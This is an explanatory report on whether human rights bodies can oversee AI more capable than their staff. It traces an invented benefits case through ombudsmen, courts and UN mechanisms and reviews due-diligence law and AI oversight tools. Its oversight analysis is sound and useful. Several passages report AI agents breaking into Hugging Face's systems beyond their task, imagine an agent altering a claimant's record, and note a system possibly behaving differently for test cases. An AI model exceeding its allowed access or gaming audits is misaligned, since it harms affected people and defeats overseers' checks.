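# Can human rights institutions oversee AI far more capable than human officials?

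## How human rights are enforced and what that takes for granted

Human rights law is a set of promises that states make, mostly by treaty, about how they will treat the people under their authority. They promise, for example, not to torture them and to give them a fair trial. In these treaties, the state is the duty-bearer, the legal term for the party that owes the duty. The United Nations counts nine "core" human rights treaties. Europe, the Americas and Africa also have regional ones, and most countries write rights into their constitutions and statutes.

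Courts, committees, commissions and individual experts enforce human rights, with no international police force behind them. They work only as fast as people can read files and hold meetings. No rights body has yet overseen an AI system far more capable than its own staff, but we can examine how these institutions work now and what conditions they need to work at all.

Seven mechanisms carry most of the load.

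| Mechanism | What starts it | Who investigates | Power to compel evidence | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | A complaint; often also the office's own decision | The office's staff | Often strong | Usually not |
| National human rights institution | A complaint or the commission's own decision | The commission's staff | Depends on national law | Usually not |
| Domestic court | A claim by someone affected | The parties, before a judge | Strong | Yes |
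| Regional human rights court | An application after the domestic courts | Judges, mostly on paper | States must cooperate, but the court cannot punish refusal | Yes, on the state |
| Individual complaint to a treaty body | A written complaint by or for a victim | Nobody beyond the two parties | None | No |
| State reporting to a treaty body | The state's own treaty duty | A committee of experts | None | No |
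| Special rapporteur | Information from victims or campaigners | The rapporteur, with UN staff | None | No |

### A stopped benefit, from the agency to the highest court

In an invented case, Lena Maro lives on a disability benefit in a European country. In March, an automated system at the benefits agency matches her file to the wages of another woman with the same name and stops her payments. The agency tells her by form letter that she no longer qualifies.

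She asks the agency to look again and gets the same letter. She then writes to the ombudsman, a public office that investigates complaints about public bodies. Its investigators may have substantial powers to obtain evidence. Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman, for example, can demand papers and summon witnesses much as a High Court judge can. But in Britain and most other places, the office cannot order an agency to pay. It makes recommendations and relies on ministers not wanting to explain in parliament why they ignored them.

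Lena could also approach her country's national human rights institution, a commission that the state funds but does not direct. Under the Paris Principles, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1993 as the standard for such commissions, they should be free to hear anyone and obtain any document they need. A commission's power to compel cooperation depends on national law, and some commissions do not take individual complaints. Its staff might care less about Lena's arrears than about whether the same mismatch had affected four thousand other people, which they can usually investigate without a complaint.

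If the agency refuses to return the money, Lena has to go to court. Once she files a claim, the agency has to answer it. The judge can order the agency to hand over its matching rules and error logs, call the official who approved the system to testify, and penalise people who defy the order. But judges in most legal systems do not look for evidence themselves, so Lena's lawyer has to suspect that a matching rule exists before asking to see it.

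Someone who loses a human rights case in a national court must normally appeal until no higher court is left before an international body will consider the complaint. Lawyers call this exhausting domestic remedies. humanrights.ch, a Swiss human rights organisation, traces the rule to the principle that international bodies supplement a state's own institutions and should stay out of anything those institutions can resolve. CRIN, a children's rights network, counts complaints to the police or an ombudsperson among the domestic steps, along with the courts, and warns that the whole process can take a long time. There are narrow exceptions for proceedings that take unreasonably long or would clearly be useless. The United Nations (2013) warned in its fact sheet on individual complaints that "mere doubts" about a remedy do not excuse anyone from trying it.

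### Taking the case abroad

Say the highest court rules against Lena three years after her payments stopped. She must then choose between a regional court and a UN committee, because the committee will refuse a matter she has already put to the regional court.

Lena has four months to apply to the European Court of Human Rights. A single judge can reject the application at the start. If it proceeds, the government responds in writing, Lena replies, and the judges usually decide without a hearing. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to help the Court establish the facts, and its judges have occasionally travelled to hear witnesses. They cannot fine a ministry for withholding a file, but they can draw inferences from the failure to provide it. Their judgment binds the state and may award compensation. The Committee of Ministers, a body of government representatives, then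 checks whether the state has complied.

Lena's options would be different elsewhere. In the Americas she would start with a commission, which decides whether to send her case to the Inter-American Court. The African Court hears individuals directly only if their state has agreed to this. Asia has no regional human rights court.

The other choice is a treaty body, a committee of independent experts that monitors how states carry out one UN treaty. Eight of these committees can take complaints from individuals, which the UN calls "individual communications". Lena's case best fits the committee for the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, because that covenant protects social security. The committee can hear her complaint only if her state has joined a separate protocol. A complaint about lost property would fail at the Human Rights Committee, because the covenant on civil and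 political rights does not protect property.

The procedure is simple enough for a layperson, as the United Nations intends. Lena does not need a lawyer, and the UN will not pay for one if she wants one. She writes in one of six official languages, names the state, sets out the facts in chronological order and attaches copies of the court decisions. She must show that the state's conduct affected her personally and directly, so she cannot challenge the matching system in the abstract on behalf of everyone it might harm.

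Once UN staff have registered the case, the state typically gets six months to respond and can use the first two months to argue that the committee should not hear it. Lena comments on the response. The committee then meets in closed session and decides the case from the written submissions. By long practice, its members take no oral evidence and do not seek independent verification of either side's claims. If the agency writes that an official reviewed Lena's file before the payments stopped, and Lena denies it, the committee has to decide between the two written statements.

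If the committee believes Lena, it publishes its finding, called "views", recommends that the state repay her and fix the system, and invites the state to report within 180 days on what it has done. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the committee keeps the case open and keeps asking. The UN regards such decisions as authoritative readings of the treaty but not as legally binding. The International Service for Human Rights, a Geneva organisation that trains advocates, says nobody can enforce the decision or penalise a state that ignores it.

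All this takes years. *HRTB Weekly Update 1* (2026) lists 1,604 registered cases pending in January 2026, and Lena should expect to wait her turn. Six years from the stopped payment to the finding would be plausible. But a committee can act more quickly to prevent irreparable harm. At any stage, it can ask a state to hold off from an action such as an execution or a deportation to a country that tortures. These requests for interim measures take several working days to process. Lost income would rarely justify one, since a state can pay it back, unless Lena was about to lose her home without it.

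### Scrutiny that does not need a plaintiff

Treaty bodies also review reports from states, a job that is older than handling complaints and much less like a lawsuit. A state that ratifies a treaty promises to report at intervals on how it is carrying out the treaty. The committee then sends the state a list of issues, and campaign groups and national human rights institutions send the committee their own accounts. A government delegation comes to answer the experts' questions, and the committee publishes its criticisms and recommendations as "concluding observations". In a simplified version, the committee sends its questions first and the state's answers serve as the report.

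Here somebody could ask Lena's government how many benefits its software had stopped in the past year and how many it had later restored. The government might not answer. Committees can review a state that sends no report, but UN staff told the chairs at the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026) that they had done so only once in 2024 and 2025. Committee members are unpaid and have other jobs, and budget cuts have taken away much of their meeting time.

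Special rapporteurs are also unpaid. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, appoints each of them to follow one theme or one country. At the session that ended in July 2026, it filled four posts, including those on torture and freedom of expression (Universal Rights Group, *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council*, 2026). Rapporteurs can publish reports, speak to the press and visit countries. They can also send letters to businesses as well as governments (ISHR, 2026).

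The letters are more flexible than anything else in the UN system. According to ISHR, they usually begin with information from victims or campaign groups, and the UN publishes them with any reply. A rapporteur can write without waiting for the domestic courts, and even before any harm has happened. *The Special Procedures of the Human Rights Council*, a guide from FIDH, an international federation of rights groups, includes "anticipated" violations among the grounds for writing. The rapporteur on extreme poverty could write about Lena's case in its first month and ask what error rate the government had thought acceptable.

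Governments can also ignore the letter. Rapporteurs and other UN experts sent 665 letters in 2024, to 124 states and 145 non-state actors, and the United Nations counted 349 replies to them that year. Experts also need a state's consent to visit. According to ISHR's *Human Rights Council members among least cooperative with UN experts*, a review of UN records up to March 2026, China had not answered 21 visit requests and Pakistan had not hosted a visit since 2012, though both sit on the Council, which appoints the experts.

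### Four things the machinery takes for granted

Lena's case goes slowly, but it goes. It does so because of four facts about it that nobody involved would think to mention.

Human rights procedures are built on the assumption that most harms can wait for a remedy. A state can repay a benefit six years late, with interest, and that is still a remedy, though a poor one. The deadlines reflect the same assumption. A state has two months to contest a complaint, six months to answer it and 180 days to report back, and the committees meet only two or three times a year. Interim measures exist for harms that cannot wait, but they were designed for cases like a deportation with a set date. They require someone to foresee the harm, and then take several working days.

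Lena also knew that something had happened to her and who had done it, because she got a letter from the agency. If the system had instead cut her benefit by a few euros a month, or ranked her low for a training scheme she had never heard of, she would not have known to complain, and there would have been no case. This difficulty is legal as well as practical, because a complainant to a treaty body must be personally affected, and someone who only suspects that a system harmed her cannot show that she was. Rapporteurs are freer, but they too depend on victims and campaigners to tell them where to look. The procedures do make some allowance for hidden victims. When a person has disappeared into secret detention, for example, someone else can complain without the usual written consent, but this still depends on somebody noticing that the person is missing.

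Courts and committees also assume that someone in the agency can explain why the payments stopped, and that a judge can follow the explanation and tell a good reason from a bad one. If the system confused two women with the same name, a competent expert with access to the logs would probably find the error in an afternoon. Treaty bodies are more vulnerable than courts when nobody can explain the decision, because they rely entirely on what the two parties write. If neither party understands the system, the committee has no other source to consult.

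The last assumption is that the losing party cares about the consequences. Domestic courts have the strongest powers, since they can seize assets and punish contempt. International bodies rely mostly on embarrassment. CRIN notes that the threat of an international complaint is sometimes enough to make a state act, but this pressure also fails regularly. ISHR found that the United States and Israel received more letters from UN experts in 2025 than any other states and gave no substantive reply to any of them. Still, all these forms of enforcement act on people with something to lose, such as a minister who wants to be re-elected, an official with a career, or a company director watching the share price.

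Human violators already strain all four assumptions. Governments hide evidence, stall, and ignore findings, and human rights institutions have spent decades learning to cope with that. AI far more capable than the officials could strain the assumptions in ways that this experience has done little to prepare the institutions for.

### What "far more capable" means in late 2026

In this report, "human officials" means investigators, judges, committee members and the staff who prepare their files. An AI system is far more capable than these officials if it is much better at the tasks of oversight, which are finding facts, following long chains of reasoning, foreseeing a rule's consequences and arguing a case. Capability also includes speed and number. AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many actions of their own with little human direction, can run in thousands of copies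 at once.

In September 2026, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for some 90 years. The agents had a solution in about 88 hours, and another AI model took 17 more to put the proof into a form that a computer could check, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar effort, company representatives said at a news conference reported in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, which an official working full time would need about four years to read at ten seconds each. A treaty body needs roughly 88 hours just to process a request for interim measures, its fastest procedure.

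Such systems are not yet better than people at everything. They do well at mathematics because a computer can check the answer, but less well where nothing can check it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that the length of task the best models could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, was doubling every four months. In November 2026 it extended its tests to work that calls for judgment. Its staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful, and the models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design tasks, up from "clearly below" it a year earlier. These results come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities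 are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested AI models on its own office work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models scored 65% on average. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the same kind of test the next month, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

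The AI of late 2026 is far ahead of any human rights official at some tasks and behind a good one at others. Much of a human rights judge's work is of the second kind. Proof-checking software cannot settle, for example, whether the state had a good enough reason to cut off someone's income. As far as anyone has shown, no system is yet ahead at both kinds of task. But the third of the four assumptions, that officials can understand what happened, fails even if the AI is ahead only in the part of the work that officials have to check.

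### Who is using the AI

How badly the assumptions fail also depends on whose AI it is.

The law is simplest where a state uses the AI itself, as in Lena's case. The agency is part of the state, and the state is the duty-bearer, so it is clear whom to complain against. If the agency used a far more capable system, the case would be harder to understand and more people might end up in Lena's position, but all seven mechanisms could still be directed at the state.

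Now suppose the agency pays Lena correctly, but her bank's fraud-detection AI freezes her account. She can sue the bank at home, but treaty bodies hear complaints only against states. To go to one, she would have to complain that her government failed in its duty to protect her from abuse by private parties. Media Defence, an organisation that supports journalists in court, points out that in digital cases the private party may have ties to more than one jurisdiction, which makes it harder to decide which state to complain about. A special rapporteur could write to the bank directly, but the bank would not have to answer.

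The hardest case is an AI agent doing harm that nobody instructed it to do. Something close to this happened in July 2026, though the victim was a company and no human rights body was involved. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that it had caught and contained a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. It had gone to the police but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

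Lena would be in the same position if an agent that a stranger abroad had set to a quite different task got into the benefits database and altered her record. She could still complain that her own government failed to secure the file, or failed to restore her money once she had pointed out the mistake. But she would have no one else to name in her complaint, and unless the agent's operator came forward, as OpenAI did, the people investigating on her behalf might not either.

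## The view that existing institutions can do it because they hold states and companies to account

Suppose an AI agent alters Lena's benefits record, and she can't identify the agent or the stranger who set it running. Many human rights lawyers would tell her that she doesn't need to, because her complaint is against her own government and a court only has to decide whether that government did enough to protect her. Judges can decide that without being cleverer than the agent, just as they can decide whether a factory inspector was negligent without knowing more chemistry than the factory's staff.

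On this view, an AI system's capability makes little legal difference, because the law judges those who built it, those who chose to use it and the government that was supposed to regulate them. That law is decades old. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights organisation, argues that the "normative foundation" for dealing with AI's effects on human rights already exists and that the remaining work is to put it into practice.

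### Liability without a known culprit

Much of the legal basis for holding states to account comes from *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras*, which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided in 1988. On September 12, 1981, armed men in civilian clothes, using a vehicle without number plates, seized a student, Manfredo Velásquez, from a car park in Tegucigalpa, the capital of Honduras. He was still missing when the court ruled nearly seven years later. Between 100 and 150 people had disappeared in Honduras in the early 1980s, and the judges had to decide what the state was answerable for if nobody could prove who had taken them.

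In Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras (1988), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state can be responsible for the act of a private person, or of someone nobody has identified, "not because of the act itself, but because of the lack of due diligence" in preventing it or responding to it. Due diligence requires the state to take reasonable steps to prevent violations, seriously investigate those that happen, try to identify and punish the culprits, and see that the victim gets compensation. The culprit's intentions are irrelevant, so the standard can be applied to harm caused by software without settling whether the software has intentions.

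Honduras had done almost none of this. Three petitions asking judges to find Velásquez and two criminal complaints produced no results. The government offered an investigation but assigned it to the armed forces, who were themselves under suspicion. It also sent the Court no evidence on the substance of the case, and the Court said it could treat silence or evasive answers as an admission. A government that could not explain what its own software had done might be in a similar position.

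For Lena, this means the government cannot close her file just because the agent is untraceable. It has breached its duty if it made no serious attempt to find out what happened, even if nobody ever identifies the agent's operator. But the judges also said that a violation does not by itself prove that a government failed in its duty to prevent it, and that an honest investigation can find nothing without breaching the duty to investigate.

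The judges also concluded that people connected with the armed forces had taken Velásquez, so they did not need the rule about unidentified culprits to find against Honduras. They added that they would have found against Honduras even without that conclusion, because the state's failure to act was proven.

### What officials ought to have known

It is harder to judge whether a state should have prevented something than whether it investigated afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights set the usual test for prevention in *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). The case concerned a London schoolteacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, who had become fixated on a pupil, Ahmet Osman. In March 1988 Paget-Lewis shot Ahmet, who survived, and killed Ahmet's father, Ali. Over the previous year someone had stolen files from the school, painted graffiti nearby and repeatedly vandalised the family's home. The police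 had met the school's staff five times in the spring of 1987, and the family argued that the police should have foreseen the attack.

The judges agreed that a state must sometimes protect one person from another's crimes. The family had to show that the authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person, and that they failed to take measures that might reasonably have averted it. The judges rejected the British government's much tougher test, under which only gross dereliction or wilful disregard would count. But they said the duty must not place an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, and the family lost on this point. No evidence had linked Paget-Lewis to the vandalism at the time, and a psychiatrist had seen him three times and found no mental illness.

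That psychiatrist would worry me if I were Lena's lawyer.

If an agent passed its developer's safety tests and then did something nobody expected, the government could point to those tests as Britain pointed to the psychiatrist. The *Osman* test also requires an identified person at risk, and an agent out of control in a benefits database threatens no particular person until it changes a record.

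A lot depends on how strictly judges read "ought to have known". Stoyanova's *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* separates three readings that the European Court tends to blur. Judges could ask (1) what science could have predicted at the time, (2) what officials would have learned if they had done their jobs, or (3) only what officials should have concluded from the information they already had. A government that never inspected its AI systems would be more likely to escape liability under the third reading than under the second, which counts what an inspection would have found. Anyone confident in the existing law is therefore relying on judges to choose one of the more demanding readings.

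### The company's share

The harm might also come from a company, like the bank whose fraud-detection AI froze Lena's account. The main international standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011). The Principles restate the state's duty to protect people from abuse by companies, give companies a responsibility to respect human rights, and call for effective remedies when either fails. They are not a treaty, and the company's "responsibility" is an expectation that no international court enforces. National courts have started to go further. UN News (2025) reported that the UN's human rights chief pointed to recent rulings in Brazil, Britain, the United States, Thailand and Colombia that companies can be answerable for abuses linked to their operations or supply chains.

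Under the Principles, companies should carry out human rights due diligence. The bank should work out how its fraud system could hurt customers, fix the problems it finds, check whether the fixes work and tell people what it has done. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), applied the Principles to states and companies that use AI without developing it. It concluded that their responsibility extends to systems made by third parties, so the bank would still be responsible if it had bought the software from another company.

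Companies do try to deny responsibility for their use of AI. The Working Group describes how Spain's football league was fined for allegedly skipping a data protection assessment before it introduced biometric identification in stadiums. The league replied that it was not responsible for processing the data. Other companies now use AI for due diligence itself, such as screening suppliers, and the Working Group says they cannot outsource their responsibility to a machine.

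Its most useful proposal for Lena is to move the burden of proof from individuals to companies and public authorities. At present, her lawyer may have to show how the bank's system went wrong. Under the proposal, the bank would have to show that it didn't, so a system too complicated for anyone to explain would weaken the bank's case rather than hers. This is probably the best way for existing law to deal with a very capable machine, though most countries would have to change their rules to adopt it.

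The Working Group drew on more than 75 written submissions, but it looked mainly at "narrow AI", meaning systems built for specific tasks, and did not cover the companies that develop AI. The UN rights office covered those companies in a separate report the same year, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The Working Group found that governments know less about AI than the companies selling it to them, and that the officials who buy it have little time to question a vendor's claims. It also found that mechanisms for remedy were already "struggling to keep up" with the ordinary systems of 2025.

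### What the UN rights office asks of states

The fullest statement of this view so far is A/HRC/62/33, a study the UN rights office published in June 2026. The study resulted from *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, a resolution the UN Human Rights Council adopted without a vote in 2025. According to García Salamanca's legal commentary, *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, the study presents due diligence for AI as an old obligation applied to a new technology.

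The office traces the obligation to two disputes. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, the tribunal held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that damaged farmland across the American border. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that it must have known about, though the judges never established who had laid them.

García Salamanca reports that, in the office's view, the features that make AI hard to govern increase a state's responsibility. Researchers have already documented biased decisions and automated errors, so a government that deploys such a system can't credibly claim that it didn't foresee the harm. The office borrows its standard from the Inter-American Court's May 2025 opinion on the climate emergency. Under that standard, states should assess risks comprehensively and in advance, using the best available science,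 and someone independent should monitor the results.

CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* reports that the office wants states to keep checking these systems from design and training data through to everyday use, rather than only once before launch. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre, in *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, adds that the checks should detect cumulative harm from several AI agents. Suppose the benefits agency's agent delays Lena's payment by a week, the bank's agent lowers her overdraft because her income looks irregular, and her landlord's agent marks her as a risky tenant. Each decision might pass its own assessment, but together they could lead to her losing the flat, which someone assessing only one of the agents would not foresee.

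The office also asks states to apply precaution in areas such as policing, border control, welfare and the military, and not to use a system there if they cannot effectively reduce its risks. García Salamanca reads this as putting the burden on the state to show that a system is safe, so that the people it affects need not prove harm. This requirement is the part of the study most relevant to AI far more capable than officials. Under it, a welfare ministry that cannot tell whether a system is safe should not use it.

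The UN human rights office recommends giving oversight bodies the mandate and resources to monitor violations. In higher-risk settings, it wants supervisory authorities to be able to investigate and to order independent audits, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. It also wants public registers of the AI that governments use. García Salamanca objects that the office's study proposes no way to enforce any of this against an unwilling or ill-equipped state, and that it closes by inviting governments to use the office's advisory services.

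### Whether there is time to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for confidence. They distinguish progress in AI research from the spread of AI through the economy, which they argue is slow because people, organisations and laws have to change first. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, courts and ombudsmen will encounter highly capable AI one use at a time and can adjust to each.

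The evidence from 2026 supports part of this. The best models were improving quickly on METR's tests, yet none of those Epoch AI tried on its own office work in November met its standard for employees. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict roughly this kind of gap between capability and useful work. The Working Group's evidence points the other way, since in 2025 it described the uptake of AI by states and businesses as rapid and mainly unregulated.

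Even if adoption is slow on average, the average may be the wrong measure, because a welfare ministry has to buy only one system to put every claimant in the country under it. With two million claimants, an error rate of half a percent would produce ten thousand cases like Lena's. None of those people could switch to another provider, as they might with a bank. AI agents can also harm people who never adopted them. Hugging Face did not choose to use the OpenAI models that broke into its systems in July 2026. So slow adoption may give employers and most public services time to adapt, but it helps someone on benefits much less if their ministry is among the first to adopt.

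### When nobody could have foreseen the act

The main objection to relying on existing law is that "ought to have known" means little if no official could have foreseen what the AI would do. The agent that altered Lena's record was working on an unrelated task, and nobody had reason to think that she in particular was in danger, so she would probably lose under *Osman*. This difficulty grows as AI improves, because predicting how a system will solve a problem may take abilities close to the system's own, and the European Court judges governments on what they could have known at the time.

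Defenders of existing law reply that officials need to foresee only the kind of harm, and case law supports them. Besides the duty in *Osman*, the European Court recognises a duty to regulate dangerous activities for everyone's protection, even when officials cannot know who the victims will be. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in 1993 and killed people living beside it, two years after an expert report had warned of the danger. The Court held Turkey responsible, although no official could have predicted the date of the explosion or who would die.

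In *Cevrioğlu v. Turkey*, a child drowned in a water-filled pit on a building site. The government said it could not have foreseen the accident because construction had only just begun. The Court answered that the authorities had issued the building permit, so they could be presumed to know about the site. A government that registers or licenses AI systems would similarly struggle to claim it did not know about them.

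Climate litigation has stretched this duty furthest. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights heard a complaint from four women and an association about Switzerland's climate policy. Nobody could trace a particular heatwave to a particular Swiss official, but the judges still found a right to effective state protection from the serious effects of climate change, according to the Court's summary, *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*. Switzerland breached this right by failing to adopt and carry out the regulations needed to limit emissions, according to a legal statement republished by Sharing4Good.

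In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice similarly said that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate emissions by private companies under its jurisdiction, and that other states' contributions do not excuse it. By the same reasoning, a court could fault a government for having no working rules for powerful AI agents without first establishing why an agent acted as it did.

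The analogy is promising, but a court would have to extend it. The four women in the Swiss case lost as individuals because the Court set an especially high threshold for anyone claiming to be a personal victim of climate change, and only the association could proceed. The judges based this arrangement on the special features of climate change and kept their general ban on complaints on behalf of the public at large, so Lena could not assume that an association of benefit claimants would be treated the same way. Even a win might change little, since Switzerland's government responded that its climate policy already met the judgment's requirements, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland*.

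Judges in climate cases could also assess a government against a measurable standard, because countries count greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes and scientists have spent decades studying their effects. The danger from AI has no equivalent unit, so a court could fault a state for having no rules but would struggle to judge whether existing rules were strict enough.

A further difficulty is that Lena's government can do little about how a company on another continent trains and tests its agents. It can still require its own agencies to secure their databases, and it can refuse to deploy a system it doesn't understand. García Salamanca notes that the UN rights office recognises such "jurisdictional gaps", where no single state oversees the whole of a system, and that the office's main answer is closer cooperation between states.

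How well existing law protects Lena may therefore depend on whether a similar breach had already happened. Before July 2026, her government might have argued that nobody could expect an AI agent to break into a database while pursuing some other task. After the Hugging Face breach, that argument is much weaker, and officials who left the benefits records unprotected would struggle to explain why. But the law offers the least protection to the first victim of each new kind of harm.

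## The view that institutions can do it only with AI of their own

Suppose a judge rules that Lena's government is responsible for everything a proper inspection of its benefits system would have found. Somebody then has to inspect a system that handles two million claimants and that its supplier updates every month. The ombudsman has a few dozen investigators, who work by reading files and interviewing staff. Some legal scholars and AI governance researchers think officials in this position need AI of their own. They argue that even if the law is good enough, people cannot find and test the evidence it calls for without help from machines.

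The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that advanced AI is not a "normal technology" that ordinary legal methods can handle. Regulators could study earlier technologies from the outside, she argues, by buying a car and crashing it, reading the patents, and using published physics and chemistry to predict what a product would do. But the companies that build the most advanced AI models keep their methods secret, universities cannot afford to build copies, and there is no established science for predicting how a model will behave. Most of what a regulator needs to know is therefore inside the companies, and hiring a few more experts would not give the regulator access to it.

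Her main remedy is "regulatory markets", which she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A government would set a result that AI companies must achieve, such as keeping the measured bias of hiring software below a fixed level. It would then license private regulators to work out the technical rules and tests, and each company would choose its regulator. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark expected these regulators to compete by inventing new tools, some based on AI. An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), gave the hypothetical example of a regulator with technology to modify the algorithms in the vehicles it oversaw.

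Companies would presumably prefer a lenient regulator, so a lot depends on how governments reward good regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023), a modelling study, found that some incentives would fail to attract good regulators, and that incentives setting regulators against AI companies would damage the market. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls for new legal infrastructure that connects AI agents to existing courts, regulators and police, and that is not owned or run by the companies that build the agents.

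Hadfield writes about regulators and courts rather than human rights bodies, which have the same problem with less money and often weaker powers. Human rights lawyers who have studied automation would use it more selectively. Veronika Fikfak and Laurence Helfer, in Verfassungsblog's *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (2025), would let software scan, sort and group complaints but oppose using it to predict whether a state has violated a treaty. An institution could follow both Hadfield and the lawyers by giving some of its work to AI and leaving the judgment to people.

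| Task for the AI | What a person still decides | A mistake that is hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a system with invented applicants | Which groups to compare, and whether a difference is justified | The system treats real people differently from test cases |
| Sorting complaints | Whether to refuse a complaint | A strong complaint sits at the bottom of the pile |
| Finding patterns across cases | Whether similar cases have the same cause | Some victims never complained |
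| Reading images and documents | What the evidence proves | The software skipped a village or a page |
| Drafting | The finding, the reasons and the remedy | The draft omits an important fact |

### Testing a system with invented applicants

Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. An ombudsman could test Lena's benefits agency the same way, on a much larger scale. An AI agent would invent thousands of claimants, each with a consistent history of jobs, addresses and illnesses. It would give half of them a name that another worker shares and keep everything else the same, then submit them all to a copy of the agency's system and compare how many payments the system stopped in each half.

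People could not do this by hand because it takes too many test cases. If the system wrongly stops one payment in 200, investigators need about 600 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one mistake, since the chance of seeing none is 0.995^600, or about 5%. To detect that the system wrongly stops 1% of payments in one group and 0.5% in another, they need roughly 4,700 cases per group by the usual statistical standards. They would have to run the whole test again after the next update.

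This is probably the best argument for giving oversight bodies their own AI, since it takes no decision away from a person. The investigators still choose what to compare and have to ask whether there is a good reason for a difference. For example, the system might stop more payments to people with several jobs because their incomes change more often.

But the ombudsman would need more than a connection to the system. Hadfield points out that someone who can only send a model questions and read its answers gets an incomplete picture. They cannot see how often real users ask such questions or what filters the company has added. The company might also change the model after the test, or route the tester's questions to a different version. An ombudsman with strong powers could demand the version records and get permission to file fictional claims, which might otherwise count as fraud, but a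 treaty body could do neither. A very capable system might also recognise the invented claimants and handle them with unusual care.

### Sorting complaints and finding patterns

A test could show that the system stops too many payments, but somebody has to read Lena's complaint to establish that it stopped hers. Sorting software would read each complaint in whatever language it arrived, pull out the dates and events, and check formal requirements such as the European Court's four-month limit. It would flag complaints involving anyone in immediate danger and suggest who should handle the others.

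Judges at the European Court of Human Rights disposed of 38,573 applications in 2025, according to its *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026). Single judges, who handle the cases that look inadmissible, decided 27,488 of them. The backlog fell to 53,450 that year but had risen again to 59,800 by the end of October 2026, according to the Court's *Statistics* (2026).

Staff at the European Court of Human Rights have produced letters from templates since 1996. They now have more than 2,300 templates and macros in 40 languages, and their system generated over 155,000 letters in 2024, according to a talk by Klaudiusz Ryngielewicz of the Court's registry in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of presentations of speakers in the exchange of views* (2026). When an application looks hopeless, a staff lawyer enters the reasons for rejecting each part of it. The software turns these reasons into a draft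 decision in mostly standard wording and sends it through a series of checks to the judge. Ryngielewicz said the Court distinguishes this rule-based automation from AI.

Fikfak (2021) reported that Robert Spano, then the Court's president, was already looking at algorithms to help with new applications. The registry is now building a platform to identify the legal problem in a new case, send the case to the right number of judges and prepare draft decisions almost automatically. Its staff are developing AI tools for part of this work.

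National courts have gone further. Brazil's Supreme Court uses a system called VICTOR to check whether cases are admissible. Each check takes a couple of seconds, compared with 44 minutes for a person, according to *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, Margaret Satterthwaite's 2025 report as UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. An institution would need to know how many good cases such a system turns away, as well as how fast it is.

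Fikfak told the Council of Europe meeting that AI should not decide whether a claim is "manifestly ill-founded", because that requires a judge's discretion. Software can check whether a claim meets the four-month deadline as well as a judge can. She also noted that nobody can appeal the European Court's decisions, so a mistake by its software could take away someone's last chance of a remedy.

Once the complaints are in a database, AI can also group them. One common method turns each complaint into a list of numbers, so that complaints with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then looks for clusters. An investigator might find Lena's complaint grouped with forty others from people who share a name with someone in work, and ask the agency for its matching rules. Fikfak and Helfer support this kind of grouping for repetitive cases. But Satterthwaite warns that groups of people who rarely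 appear in court data may lack access to the courts rather than have few legal problems. Clustering cannot find people who never complained, but a test with invented applicants might show that the system mistreats people like them.

### What models make of human rights material

This approach works only if the models interpret text correctly. Two tests from 2026 suggest that the models are better at recalling the law and recognising a person's situation than at drawing conclusions from them.

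In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested language models on scenarios about the right to water, which they recruited human rights experts to check. In one scenario, thousands of people in a poor settlement depend on a few communal taps that are often dry, while the government prioritizes industrial projects in its budget. The models had to identify the kind of failure, pick the treaty article that applied, rank the relevant rules and propose remedies. Each model answered every question several times, with the multiple-choice options in a different order each time.

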